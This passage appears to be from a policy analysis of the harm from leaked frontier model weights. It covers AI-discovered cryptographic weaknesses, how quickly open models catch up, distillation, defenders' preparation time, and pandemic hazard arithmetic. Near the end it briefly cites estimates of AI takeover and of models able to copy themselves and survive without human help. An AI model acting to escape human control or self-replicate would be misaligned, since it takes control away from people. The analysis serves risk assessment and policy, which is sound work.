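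A leak would nevertheless add little to this kind of fraud. Models from 2024 could already write persuasive emails, and open models can do so today, so the floor was already above T for such emails. A leak might matter more for harder frauds, such as those that involve long conversations with thousands of victims at once.

### Encryption and the warning of December 2026

Encryption is a special case because a repair can't protect messages that somebody has already copied. When a browser connects to a bank, the two computers agree on a secret key over a line that someone might be recording. Common methods for doing this, such as RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography, depend on mathematical problems that ordinary computers can't solve in a useful time but a large enough quantum computer could. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology therefore published replacements in 2024, called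 post-quantum cryptography. Two of them, ML-KEM for agreeing on keys and ML-DSA for digital signatures, rely on problems about lattices, which are grids of points in many dimensions.

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic published four papers on lattices, produced with unreleased Claude models. One described a quantum attack on some of the problems behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA, but the attack is faster than earlier methods only at sizes far beyond those in use. NPR's *Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption* (2026) reported that it would need at least 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum bits, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe. Anthropic said the long-term implications were slightly different. According to The Block's *'A complete nothingburger'* (2026), the company lost some confidence in "structured" lattices, which both standards use for efficiency, and gained confidence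 in unstructured ones.

MeriTalk's *Anthropic Research Reinforces Case for Post-Quantum Migration* reports that the Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of 21 independent cryptographers, agreed that the attack fell far short of breaking either standard. But the group expects researchers to improve the attack soon, according to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Found A Theoretical Weakness In Quantum-Resistant Encryption*. In July, Anthropic had also disclosed an attack, found with Mythos Preview, on HAWK, a proposed post-quantum signature method.

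Two days after the lattice papers, the NSA (2026) issued a more worrying statement. It said that AI companies had privately disclosed "recent discoveries that impact the security of some cryptographic systems currently in use", and that these, together with existing concerns about quantum computing, were a "significant threat" to systems that protect sensitive information. The NSA did not name the companies or the affected systems. It urged operators of the government's most sensitive networks to move to post-quantum methods immediately.

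A joint statement from the NSA and two other US cybersecurity bodies said the discoveries "do not present an immediate and widespread threat" (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). The two statements are compatible if the discoveries weaken some systems but don't yet make it practical to break them. A US official said the NSA's warning concerned a different discovery from the one Anthropic had published, according to a Wall Street Journal report carried in Hindustan Times' *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances*.

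Outsiders can't yet judge how serious the unnamed discoveries are. According to La Nación's *Tech companies back US call to upgrade encryption systems*, Matthew Prince, chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, wrote that his company had been briefed and that "it's a big deal". Cloudflare sells security services, but it also had information that most commentators lacked. In *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026), experts said there was no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption. NIST (2026) said it remained confident in its post-quantum standards.

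The NSA's advice suggests that the weakness is in older methods. According to iTnews' *NSA says get off TLS 1.2 to start post-quantum migration*, the agency told operators to remove weaker elliptic-curve and Diffie-Hellman options and adopt the strongest versions of ML-KEM and ML-DSA. It would be strange to recommend those if the secret discovery had broken them. But this is only a clue, since the government already wanted organisations to leave the older methods because of quantum computers.

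### Recorded messages and stolen methods

The NSA says adversaries are already collecting encrypted information to read later, a practice that CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* calls "Harvest Now Decrypt Later". Once a spy agency has recorded a message, the sender can't re-encrypt that copy with something stronger. The message stays at risk until its contents no longer matter.

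The cryptographer Michele Mosca expressed the problem as a simple inequality. Let X be the number of years that information must stay secret, Y the number of years until an organisation has finished changing its encryption, and Z the number of years until someone can break the old method. Some recorded messages will be exposed while they still matter if

X + Y > Z.

The White House memorandum *M 26 15 Execution of the Migration to Post Quantum Cryptography* (June 2026) covers federal agencies but excludes national security systems. According to MeriTalk, it requires the most important systems to use post-quantum key agreement by the end of 2030 and post-quantum signatures by the end of 2031. The remaining systems have until 2035. If an agency whose records must stay secret for 20 years meets the 2030 deadline, and somebody breaks the old key agreement method at the end of 2040, traffic recorded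 from 2021 to 2030 will still be sensitive. Meeting the deadline early would shorten that period, but nothing can now protect what adversaries recorded before 2026.

Devices use digital signatures to check that an update comes from the maker, so an attacker who can forge one can install malicious software. Old recordings don't help an attacker forge signatures, so changing the signature method in time solves the problem. But some devices have the method fixed in their hardware, and the NSA warns that equipment bought without post-quantum protection may need costly replacement. New purchases for national security systems must therefore use quantum-resistant methods from 1 January 2027, as Free Press Journal's *AI Fear* explains.

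If an AI model discovers a practical way to break a cipher, people can write the method down and run it without the model. The method might fit on a few pages, whereas a large model's weights take up hundreds of gigabytes, so the method would be easier to steal and harder to guard. CBS News points out that AI companies have recently proved vulnerable to hacking, and that any code-breaking method they discover could be stolen too. If the method leaked, deleting the model or recovering every copy of its weights would not remove the danger.

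Keeping a method secret may also fail if the model leaks. Someone with the weights could ask the model to attack the same cipher and might get the same answer, especially if they knew that one existed. The NSA's announcement revealed to every government that AI had found something, though not where to look. According to The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography* (2026), the joint statement predicts that criminals and hostile states will gain such capabilities in time. Another company's model might also find the same method independently.

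Vinod Vaikuntanathan, a cryptographer at MIT, told NPR that people with the best AI models should be encouraged to try to break encryption, because nothing else would do more to make researchers trust it. Publishing a method of breaking encryption before it becomes practical also gives defenders time to change their systems. If the method already works, publishing it would immediately expose everyone who hasn't upgraded, along with all the traffic adversaries have recorded.

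Hybrid encryption combines an older method with a post-quantum one, so an attacker has to break both. If each had a 10 per cent chance of failing within 20 years, and the failures were independent, the chance of both failing would be 1 per cent. AI makes independence less certain, because a model good enough at mathematics to break one method might also break the other.

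## How long a leak makes a difference once open models catch up

If a hazardous model leaks in January and a company publishes an equally capable open-weight model in July, the leak has raised the capability floor only six months early. This is the main objection to calling the leak a permanent harm. Its strength depends on how quickly open models catch up and whether they do so in the abilities that matter for harm.

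Subtracting the open baseline, B(t), from the floor after a leak gives what the leak adds:

max(B(t), C) − B(t) = max(0, C − B(t)).

This amount is largest on the day of the leak. It shrinks as open models improve and reaches zero on the catch-up date.

For a particular task, the leak can stop making a difference before open models match the leaked model. It makes a difference to a task that needs capability T only while B(t) < T ≤ C. In the earlier example, in which GPT-5 leaks on its release day, suppose that T is 148 on Epoch AI's index. Kimi K2.5 passed that level on 27 January 2026, 173 days after the imagined leak, although no open model matched GPT-5 until day 243. If T were 144, the leak would have made no difference to the task, because the best open model was already good enough on the day of the leak.

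### How far behind open models are

Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that the best open-weight models trailed the leading closed ones by an average of three months on its general index. It puts the average since January 2026 at four months. The gap in scores was eight points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

Open models seem to be further behind in hacking. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published its first comparison, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which matched each open model with an earlier closed model that performed about as well. On 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw or taking a program apart to see how it works, GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. On simulated network attacks, it only got as far as Opus 4.5, released almost seven months before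 GLM-5.2. It kept pace with Opus 4.6 for the first 11 of 32 steps and then stalled. AISI can't tell whether the model lacked the hacking skill for the next step or the ability to stick to a long plan.

AISI had measured a gap of six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025, so the gap had narrowed. But it warned that the result doesn't predict whether open models will match the large jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026. It also tested only hacking, and said the result doesn't support conclusions about other abilities.

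A later measurement somewhat supports that caution. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that in October 2026 the best open model on its hacking index, GLM-5.3, matched the score the best closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. Epoch also found a lag of about seven months on a visual reasoning test that uses photographs of half-built IKEA furniture.

| Who measured it | Ability tested | Lag of open models |
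|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | General index, estimate from 2025 | 3 months |
| Epoch AI | General index, since January 2026 | 4 months |
| AISI | Hacking, open models from January to September 2025 | 6 to 10 months |
| AISI | Hacking, short tasks, GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| AISI | Hacking, simulated networks, GLM-5.2 | almost 7 months |
| Epoch AI | Hacking index, GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | Visual reasoning about furniture | about 7 months |

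The lag has been much longer in the past. According to *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, open developers took more than a year to match GPT-4, with Meta's largest Llama 3 model. But DeepSeek published R1, the first really capable open reasoning model, only four months after OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1-preview, in September 2024. The speed of catch-up therefore depends partly on whether open developers can work out how the closed model works.

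Once open models catch up, a misuser may also prefer them because they are cheaper. AISI estimated that one long attempt at its simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although DeepSeek's model didn't get as far. These estimates use the developers' prices for hosted models, and the cost on a private machine would differ.

### Why the estimates differ

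Some of the variation in the table comes from the choice of test. A general index rewards mathematics and programming, where open developers have focused, and many of its questions are public. If open developers train on those questions more than closed ones do, even by accident, the true catch-up date is later than the index suggests. AISI's figures may err the other way, because it didn't tune its set-up for the open models and so probably underestimated them slightly.

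The method of counting matters just as much. Most of these studies start with an open model and identify when closed models first reached its level. For example, *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) finds that GLM-5.2 matched GPT-5.4, a model from 3.4 months earlier, on a different index, where both scored about 51. By then Anthropic's Fable 5 had scored 60, and the 3.4-month gap doesn't show when an open model would reach that score.

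A leak makes a difference until an open model matches the leaked one, so its duration has to be counted forward from the closed model. Counting backward from the open model can give a shorter lag, as Epoch's scores show. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6 came out on 20 April 2026 with a score of 151.6. The first closed model to score at least that much was Gemini 3 Pro, released 153 days earlier, so counting backward gives a lag of about five months. But Gemini 3 Pro scored 153.5, so if it had leaked on its release day, the leak would still have made a difference of almost two points when Kimi K2.6 came out.

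Open models can therefore take longer than the average lag of four months to match a particular leading model. They took about eight months to match GPT-5, though the exact date depends on the edition of the index. In the edition used in the earlier table, GLM-5.1 matched GPT-5 on 7 April. Another edition gives GLM-5.1 149.9, just short of GPT-5's 150.0, which moves the catch-up date to the release of Kimi K2.6 thirteen days later. Point gaps also aren't comparable between editions. Epoch once likened a seven-point gap to the one between o3 and GPT-5, which are less than three points apart in its later table.

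All these lags also start from the closed model's public release, but a leak may happen earlier or later. Suppose a thief publishes a model's weights on 1 February, the company starts selling the model on 1 April, and an open model matches it on 1 September. The usual measure would give a lag of five months, but the leak would have raised the floor for seven. If the thief had published the weights on 1 August, the leak would have raised the floor for one month.

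### Abilities that open models may not match

Open models improve faster in some fields than in others, so applying the formula to each field separately is more accurate than using a single catch-up date. If C_d is the leaked model's ability in field d and B_d(t) is the best open model's ability at time t, the leak adds max(0, C_d − B_d(t)) in that field.

Even within hacking, open models can match closed ones at one skill and trail far behind at another. The model card for GLM-5.3, *GLM-5.3* (2026), gives its scores on CyberGym, which tests whether a model can find known flaws, and on ExploitBench, which tests whether it can turn flaws into working attacks. Suppose Fable 5 had leaked before GLM-5.3's weights became public on 28 August 2026. On that day the leak would have added this much:

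| Skill | Fable 5 | GLM-5.3 | Added by the leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding flaws (CyberGym) | 83.8 | 84.5 | 0 |
| Writing exploits (ExploitBench) | 78.0 | 54.4 | 23.6 |

Z.ai ran these tests on its own model, so the exact numbers should be read with some caution, but independent testers found the same pattern in another leading open model. The Decoder reports that AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, jointly tested Moonshot AI's Kimi K3. It was better at hacking than GLM-5.2 but far behind the leading US models on offensive tasks, and its safeguards did not block exploit development.

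The gap could last much longer in biology if open developers filter their training data, as Tse and colleagues recommend in the framework that Z.ai co-wrote. Suppose a model that scores 60 per cent on a hard virology test leaks on 1 January 2027. Six months later, the leading open models match it on general tests but score only 30 per cent on virology because their developers filtered the training data. If nobody publishes an unfiltered model of the same strength until 1 January 2030, the leak stops adding to general ability after six months but raises the best virology score among openly available models by 30 points for three years.

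During those years, a misuser could have a newer open model plan the work, run the software, and pass the virology questions to the leaked model. The leaked model would still be useful as a specialist long after it had become a poor general assistant.

This depends on nearly every capable open developer filtering well, and a recommendation in a framework is weak evidence that they will. None of the lags in the first table covers biology, and AISI's warning means its hacking figures can't be applied to biology either. So nobody can say with much confidence how long a leak of a virology-capable model would matter, but if filtering becomes common, a general index is likely to underestimate it.

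### When open developers hold back

The open baseline rises only when somebody publishes better weights. All four open models that set it in the GPT-5 example came from Chinese companies: Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Z.ai. If a few companies, or one government, became more cautious, the baseline could stop rising for a while.

Z.ai gave an early sign of such caution when it announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), the company said it would delay publishing the weights for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. Selected security partners could use the model in controlled environments while Z.ai strengthened its safeguards. In eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*, Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI says that, to his knowledge,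 no Chinese developer had publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds before.

Cornelißen (2026) reports in *GLM-5.3* that the weights then appeared on Hugging Face on 28 August. The model card later showed more than 400,000 downloads in a month. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts Z.ai's temporary restriction with OpenAI and Anthropic's requirement that organisations register before using the models most capable of exploiting flaws.

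A two-week delay in publishing open weights adds little to the time a leak makes a difference. Suppose a closed model exactly as capable as GLM-5.3 had leaked on 1 July 2026. The leak would have raised the capability floor for 44 days if Z.ai had published GLM-5.3's weights at the announcement, and for 58 days with the delay.

A leak from a closed developer would be more damaging if open developers responsibly delayed or withheld dangerous models. Tse and colleagues recommend a staged or restricted release for models with tolerable risks, and suspending the release of any model that crosses a "red line", such as a dangerous level of hacking or biological ability. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) similarly proposes that developers use rigorous risk assessment to decide how open to make a model. If open developers followed this advice, B(t) would rise until it came close to the dangerous level and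 then stop. A leaked model above that level would then be the only such model a misuser could obtain.

Suppose a model with dangerous hacking ability leaks on 1 January 2027 and open developers are six months behind. Without restraint, they would match it on 1 July 2027. If they all matched it then but kept their weights private for another year, the leak would raise the floor for 18 months.

A single company can end such restraint. If five companies could each publish a model at that level, and each had an 80 per cent chance of holding back in any given year, the chance that all five held back would be 0.8⁵, or about 33 per cent, for one year and under 4 per cent for three years. These figures are illustrative and assume that the companies decide independently. A law that binds all of them could make restraint much more likely to last.

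China proposed rules of that kind on 16 October 2026. The draft adds 40 technologies to the country's export-control list, 23 of them related to AI. According to Colville in *CAICT Warns of a Robotics Bubble*, companies would need a licence to export the weights of a model that has at least two trillion parameters, took at least 10²⁶ calculations to train or ranks in the top ten of a leaderboard. Kimi K3 is over the size limit. The draft would ban outright the export of AI with powerful hacking abilities, including high success rates at writing malicious code and evading defences.

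The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* reports that China's commerce ministry gave the risk of misuse against critical infrastructure as a reason for the curbs. But the proposal exempts technology that is already public and promises simpler procedures, such as automatic licences, for open-source exports. If officials routinely approved those licences, the capability available from open models would hardly change. Colville says the key question is whether the rules will mean extra paperwork or real control over open models.

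The rules began affecting companies before they were final. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) notes that exporters must already register any transfer of the listed technologies, which will give officials better data for the final decision. The ministries took comments until 15 November. According to Shivam's *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (2026), the commerce ministry said foreign customers could still use Chinese models through websites, apps and hosted services. Access of this kind wouldn't raise the capability floor.

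American opinion on open models is divided. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, responded to GLM-5.3 by warning about open-weight models with near state-of-the-art hacking skills, and Axios reported in August that the Trump administration appeared to be considering ways to regulate open models. Companies that depend on open models defend them. Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* says that they encourage competition and prevent customers from being locked in to one provider, though it concedes that published weights are "beyond the original developer's control". Nvidia sells the chips that run open models, and OpenAI sells closed models that compete with them, so both have a commercial interest in the outcome.

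### Developers who build on the leaked model

A leak can also help weaker developers make better models of their own. This increases the leak's total effect, even though the formula's result looks better because the leaked files become obsolete sooner.

The reason is that B(t) is what the floor would have been without the leak. Nobody can observe that after a leak has happened. An analyst would have to estimate it from the open models that developers actually publish, and if some of those owe part of their ability to the leaked weights, the estimate will be too high. Let O(t) be the capability of the best open model published after the leak. The full effect of the leak is then

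max(C, O(t)) − B(t).

Suppose a model with C = 170 leaks on 1 January 2027, when the best open model scores 162. Without the leak, open models would have gained one point a month and reached 170 on 1 September. Instead, a developer uses the leaked weights to build a model that scores 173 and publishes it on 1 May. An observer sees open models overtake the leaked model after four months, but the leak raises the floor for eleven months, because without it the best open model would have scored 166 on 1 May and would not have reached 173 until 1 December. For the last seven of those months, misusers have a better model than the leaked one.

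GLM-5.3 shows how much a developer can improve a model whose weights it already has. According to its model card, it uses the same base model as GLM-5.2, released about two months earlier, and all of the improvement came from further training. Its ExploitBench score rose from 24.4 to 54.4. On ExploitGym, another exploitation test, it solved 130 of 869 tasks within a six-hour limit per task, against 39 for GLM-5.2. This is a far bigger gain than OpenAI's researchers got from training gpt-oss further in hacking. Z.ai had its own training methods and plenty of experience, so a small criminal group couldn't expect the same result, but a rival company or a state laboratory might.

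A reputable company would have legal and commercial reasons not to publish a modified copy of stolen weights. Distilling the leaked model into one of its own would be easier to hide. People already suspect developers of doing this with hosted models. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that researchers at the security company Graphistry suggested Z.ai's GLM-5.2 might be an illegal distillation of GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8. Nobody has proved it, and Z.ai did not respond to Axios.

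Distillation would be easier with a leaked model. The operator of a hosted model can limit requests and hide the model's intermediate reasoning. Someone with the weights can ask unlimited questions and see all of the reasoning, along with the probability the model gives to every possible next word. Those probabilities carry more information than the finished answer.

It is unclear how much a leak would speed up open developers. If they already get most of what they need from hosted models, access to the weights would add little. A leak would help them most if the model contained something they hadn't worked out themselves, as o1-preview did in 2024.

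### The time to prepare

Even when open models catch up quickly, a leak takes away time that defenders could have used. AISI calls the gap between closed and open models "preparation time", during which defenders with access to the best closed models can act before others get the same abilities without the safeguards.

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) explains why there is usually a gap between the first developers to reach an ability and the rest. As chips and training methods improve, reaching a given ability requires less spending on computing power, so more developers can afford it. The same improvements let the developers with the most computing power reach new abilities first. A dangerous ability is therefore likely to appear at a few large companies and spread from there, which gives those companies a chance to warn governments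 and governments a chance to build defences.

The AI policy researcher Helen Toner named this period an "adaptation buffer" in *Nonproliferation Is the Wrong Approach to AI Misuse* (2025). She argued that trying to stop AI capabilities from spreading is a poor long-term plan, because the cost of reaching any given level falls so quickly, and that society should use the buffer to become more resilient. If capabilities spread as she expects, a leak doesn't change which ones misusers eventually get, but it can eliminate most of the buffer on the day it happens.

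Mythos Preview can serve as an example. Anthropic gave it to selected defenders on 7 April 2026 through Project Glasswing. If an open model had matched it six months later, they would have had 183 days. Now suppose that somebody had published the weights on 23 April, when the unauthorised group reportedly still had access. Defenders would have had 16 days. Verizon found that organisations took about 55 days to fix half of the flaws that attackers were known to be using. At that pace, the share of flaws still open when misusers got the model would have been

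0.5^(16/55) ≈ 82 per cent with the leak, and 0.5^(183/55) ≈ 10 per cent without it.

The real difference would probably be smaller, because patching slows down after the first months and software makers first have to write the patches. The six-month figure is also a guess based on past lags. Given AISI's warning about the April jump, open models may take longer to catch up, and then defenders would lose more.

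Preparing for biological misuse takes longer than preparing for hacking. The American rules on screening DNA orders, issued in November 2026, take eleven months to come into full effect, longer than any lag measured for hacking. If open models caught up in biology within six months, the rules would come too late even without a leak, though a leak would lengthen the period without them. If open developers filtered their data and stayed behind for three years, the rules could, without a leak, be in force well before the ability spread. A leak does the most damage to preparation when open models would otherwise have lagged long enough for the work to be finished.

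The value of the buffer depends on how much defensive work gets done before the ability spreads. Some defenders do use the time. Glasswing's participants fixed flaws during theirs, and Z.ai says that its models have found more than 2,400 flaws in open-source software, which it began to list publicly on the day it announced GLM-5.3. But governments ignored many warnings about pandemics, and software owners leave known flaws open for years.

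Defenders know when an open model is published, and they can test it and warn people about what it does. If a thief passes stolen weights around privately, defenders get no such notice, so they may go on planning for a buffer that has already ended.

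## Adding up the harm over the years after a leak

A leak could lead to a disaster within weeks, but it is more likely to make a disaster slightly more probable in each year that the leaked model gives attackers something they couldn't get elsewhere. The total expected harm depends on how large that extra chance is, how long it lasts and whether it shrinks. If two leaks add the same risk for six months, but one then stops adding risk while the other continues at the same rate for thirty years, the second causes sixty times as much expected harm.

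### The chance in a single year

The hazard rate is the chance per year that a given kind of disaster happens. For a deliberate attack, it depends on four quantities. Let N be the number of people who would like to carry out the attack, a the share of them who try in a given year, s the chance that an attempt would succeed if nobody stopped it, and d the share of those successes that defences prevent. Then

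h = N × a × s × (1 − d).

Strictly, this is the expected number of disasters per year, but when the number is small it is almost the same as the chance of at least one disaster in a year.

The numbers in this example are invented, and nobody knows the real ones. Suppose 1,000 people in the world want to cause a pandemic and 1 per cent of them try each year, making ten attempts. Without the leaked model, 1 attempt in 10,000 would succeed if there were no defences, and defences stop half of those. The hazard is 10 × 0.0001 × 0.5 = 0.0005, or 0.05 per cent a year. If the leaked model triples the chance of success, the hazard rises to 0.15 per cent. The leak therefore adds 0.1 percentage points a year.

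*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) applies nearly the same product to hacking. It multiplies the number of attackers by their attempts per year, the chance of success and the harm from each success to get the expected economic damage per year. It also separates the ways AI can raise that figure, which are making each attack more likely to work, letting attackers launch more attacks, and letting them go after larger and better-defended victims. The last of these raises the harm per disaster, which the hazard rate doesn't include.

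The people a model draws in are usually less able than those who would have tried anyway, so estimates should give their attempts a lower success rate. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) does this for a model as capable as Mythos Preview. In its estimates, low-skilled newcomers try the most difficult intrusions and mostly fail, so they succeed less often than established attackers. In the pandemic example, suppose the model's notoriety raises the share who try from 1 to 1.5 per cent, and the five extra attempts each have a 1 in 10,000 chance of success even with the model's help. They add 0.025 percentage points to the yearly hazard. They would add three times as much if they had the same success rate as the other attempts.

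An average value of s can therefore be badly misleading. Zhang argues that developers' risk assessments routinely leave their assumptions about attackers unstated. This matters because multiplying a success rate measured on undergraduates by a number of trained virologists gives little information about the hazard. It is better to calculate the hazard for each group separately and add the results.

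### From one year to many

If the hazard in some year is h, the chance of getting through that year without a disaster is 1 − h, which for small h is very close to e^(−h). The chance of getting through several years is the product of the yearly chances, and multiplying exponentials means adding their exponents. The chance of at least one disaster by year T is therefore

P(T) = 1 − exp(−(h₁ + h₂ + … + h_T)).

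If the hazard stays at 0.1 per cent a year, P is 9.5 per cent after a century and 63 per cent after a thousand years. It keeps rising towards 100 per cent, which is the mathematical reason to worry about a small risk that never ends.

If the hazard halves every five years, the yearly figures add up to a fixed limit. Starting from 0.1 per cent, the sum can never exceed

0.001 × 5 ÷ ln 2 ≈ 0.0072,

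so the chance of a disaster stays below 0.72 per cent even if the copies survive forever. Three quarters of that total falls in the first ten years.

A hazard that keeps falling can still add up to an infinite total. If it were 0.1 per cent in the first year, half that in the second, a third in the third and so on, the sum would grow without limit, but very slowly: P would be 0.4 per cent after thirty years and about 0.75 per cent after a thousand. P also gets close to 100 per cent eventually if the hazard falls and then levels off above zero, which could happen if defences improve enough to stop most attackers but never stop the rest.

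Hacking should be closer to the finite case than biology is. RAND found that zero-day exploits lasted 6.9 years on average. If the extra hazard from a leaked hacking model faded at the corresponding rate, the total would be about 6.9 times the hazard in the first year, however long people kept the files. Old equipment and careless new code would push the total up, and faster patching would push it down. The hazard from an unchanged pathogen may not fade in this way if the population has no immunity.

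Uncertainty about the size of the hazard also affects the long-run chance of disaster. Suppose there is an even chance that a leaked model adds nothing and an even chance that it adds a 0.2 per cent chance of disaster each year. The average is 0.1 per cent a year, and over thirty years the chance of a disaster is 2.9 per cent, about the same as if the hazard were certainly 0.1 per cent. But the chance can't rise above 50 per cent over any length of time, because there is an even chance that the leak is harmless. A permanent floor therefore makes disaster inevitable only if the extra hazard is certain to be above zero and to stay there.

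### A pandemic estimate, added up three ways

The best-known public estimate comes from *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?* (2025), by Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. Greenblatt considered models that could significantly help amateurs make biological weapons. He thought that publishing their weights would raise the chance of a pandemic like Covid-19, which he says killed around 30 million people, by "somewhat more than 0.1%" a year. He called the estimate quite uncertain because it depends heavily on how many even slightly competent bioterrorists there are.

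The table uses his figures, rounded to 0.1 per cent and 30 million deaths, purely as an illustration.

| Extra hazard from the leak | Chance of a pandemic within 30 years | Expected deaths within 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% a year throughout | 3.0% | 900,000 |
| Starts at 0.1%, halves every five years as defences improve | 0.7% | 213,000 |
| 0.1% a year, ends after six months when open models catch up | 0.05% | 15,000 |

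Expected deaths are the sum of the hazards multiplied by 30 million, which in the first row is 30 × 0.001 × 30 million. In all three rows, by far the most likely outcome is that the leak causes no pandemic.

The last row counts only the harm the leak adds before open models catch up, so it shows how much good preventing this one leak would have done. The danger continues after that, and the first two rows show how much danger the world is in.

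Six months is a guess at how long open models will take to catch up, and the average wait matters more than the most likely one. Suppose there is a 90 per cent chance that they catch up in six months and a 10 per cent chance that they take ten years, perhaps because open developers filter biology out of their training data. The average wait is then 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 10 = 1.45 years, so the leak adds an expected 43,500 deaths. More than two thirds of those deaths come from the ten-year case.

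The hazard could also grow. Greenblatt expected the danger to increase as researchers design more dangerous viruses and the designs become public. If these designs, or cheaper laboratory automation, doubled the extra hazard every ten years, the chance over thirty years would be 9.6 per cent and the expected deaths about 3 million.

Greenblatt estimated about 100,000 expected deaths a year, much more than the table implies, since 0.1 per cent of 30 million is only 30,000. To reach 100,000 with pandemics the size of Covid-19, the extra hazard would have to be about 0.33 per cent a year, which is more than "somewhat" above 0.1. An extra hazard of 0.15 per cent and an average of 67 million deaths would also give about 100,000. He does say that the harm has a heavy tail, meaning that a few extremely deadly events account for much of the average, and that one well-publicised attack might inspire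 others. But he doesn't show the multiplication, so the gap is a reason to treat both figures as rough. At 0.33 per cent a year, every death toll in the table would be about 3.3 times as high.

He also compares a world with such open models to one where nobody publishes them and hosted models have good safeguards. That suits a first leak well, but not a leak that happens when comparable open models are already available.

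The estimate applies only to models that help amateurs that much. Greenblatt gave perhaps a 35 per cent chance that OpenAI's o3, tested as thoroughly as possible, was above such a threshold. He was writing before the 2025 laboratory trial, which found little uplift among novices, so the figure for o3 should probably be lower now. Nobody has run an equivalent trial on the stronger models of late 2026.

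One reader of the post thought 0.1 per cent was too low. Another thought it was too high, and pointed to a contest in which the security expert Bruce Schneier collected ideas for cheap and very damaging terrorist attacks. The contest drew plenty of ideas, but terrorists have hardly used any of them, which suggests that few terrorists are trying to kill as many people as possible. Greenblatt accepted that this lowers the risk substantially, but replied that a few slightly competent attempts would be enough to produce probabilities this low. Both points are about N and a, the two terms in the formula that no test of a model can measure.

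Defences lower the figures in every row, and their effects multiply. Greenblatt guessed that removing virology from a model's training data might cut the risk by a factor of two or three, and that much better screening of DNA orders could remove most of the remaining risk at this level of capability. If filtering the data halved the hazard and screening stopped 60 per cent of the remaining attacks, a hazard of 0.1 per cent a year would fall to 0.001 × 0.5 × 0.4, or 0.02 per cent. Expected deaths over thirty years would fall from 900,000 to 180,000. This assumes that the two defences work independently. They might not, because an attacker with the skill to restore the missing knowledge may also be better at getting past a supplier's checks.

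### Could openness be worth the deaths?

Greenblatt nonetheless concluded that publishing such models probably does more good than harm. This position is unusual because most defenders of open models argue that the danger is small.

He doubted that the ordinary economic benefits of publishing the weights would outweigh the expected harm. He valued each life at $1 million to $10 million, including wider economic damage, which put the expected cost at $100 billion to $1 trillion a year. To match that, publishing the weights would have to raise economic output by roughly 0.1 to 1 per cent compared with offering the same model as a hosted service.

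His case rests on a much larger danger, that AI systems will eventually take control from humans. He put the chance of this at roughly 30 per cent, and expected deaths from this and other sources at perhaps 20 per cent of humanity. Open weights could lower the risk by letting safety researchers outside the AI companies retrain powerful models and study their internal workings, which hosted access doesn't allow, and by showing the public more clearly what AI can do.

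The argument depends heavily on the size of that danger. On his figures, advanced AI would cause 1.6 billion expected deaths (20% of 8 billion people), and the pandemics would cause 1 million (100,000 a year for ten years). Openness would prevent as many deaths as it caused if it lowered the expected deaths from advanced AI by one part in 1,600. But nobody can measure an effect that small, or even be sure of its direction. Greenblatt notes that open weights also help outsiders make AI more capable, which he thinks is probably bad. If that effect were slightly stronger than the benefit to safety research, the same arithmetic would put the expected deaths from openness far above those from the pandemics alone.

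A commenter on the post also questioned the research benefit, writing that safety researchers had barely used the weights of DeepSeek's large models R1 and V3 and mostly worked with much smaller ones. If so, most of the benefit could come from publishing small models, which would become dangerous later than large ones. Greenblatt agreed that the benefit was quite uncertain, but pointed out that people do use Llama models with 70 billion parameters and predicted that they would move to somewhat larger ones.

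Even so, he didn't recommend releasing such models. He described doing so as "a large tax in blood" for an uncertain gain, said he wouldn't campaign for it, and advised people worried mainly about AI takeover not to campaign against it either. He expected open weights to become harmful once models could speed up progress in AI algorithms by about half, or copy themselves and survive without human help, and probably also once they could significantly speed up research into new biological weapons. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* is more cautious. It says the benefits may outweigh the added risk for models that are not capable enough to be dangerous, and that even this depends on how much risk decision-makers are willing to accept.

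A leak would bring only some of these benefits. Public awareness would probably rise, perhaps more than after an ordinary release. But a university or safety organisation that wants to study a stolen model has to consult its lawyers, and may not be able to publish the results. Many of the advantages that Tse and colleagues list for open weights also depend on legitimate organisations adopting the model. A hospital that wants to keep patient records on its own machines, or a company adapting a model to a neglected language, can't easily build on weights whose owner may sue. The risk of a lawsuit doesn't deter people planning an attack. A leak of a frontier model may also reveal training methods that competitors hadn't discovered, and Greenblatt counts such disclosure as a reason against publishing.

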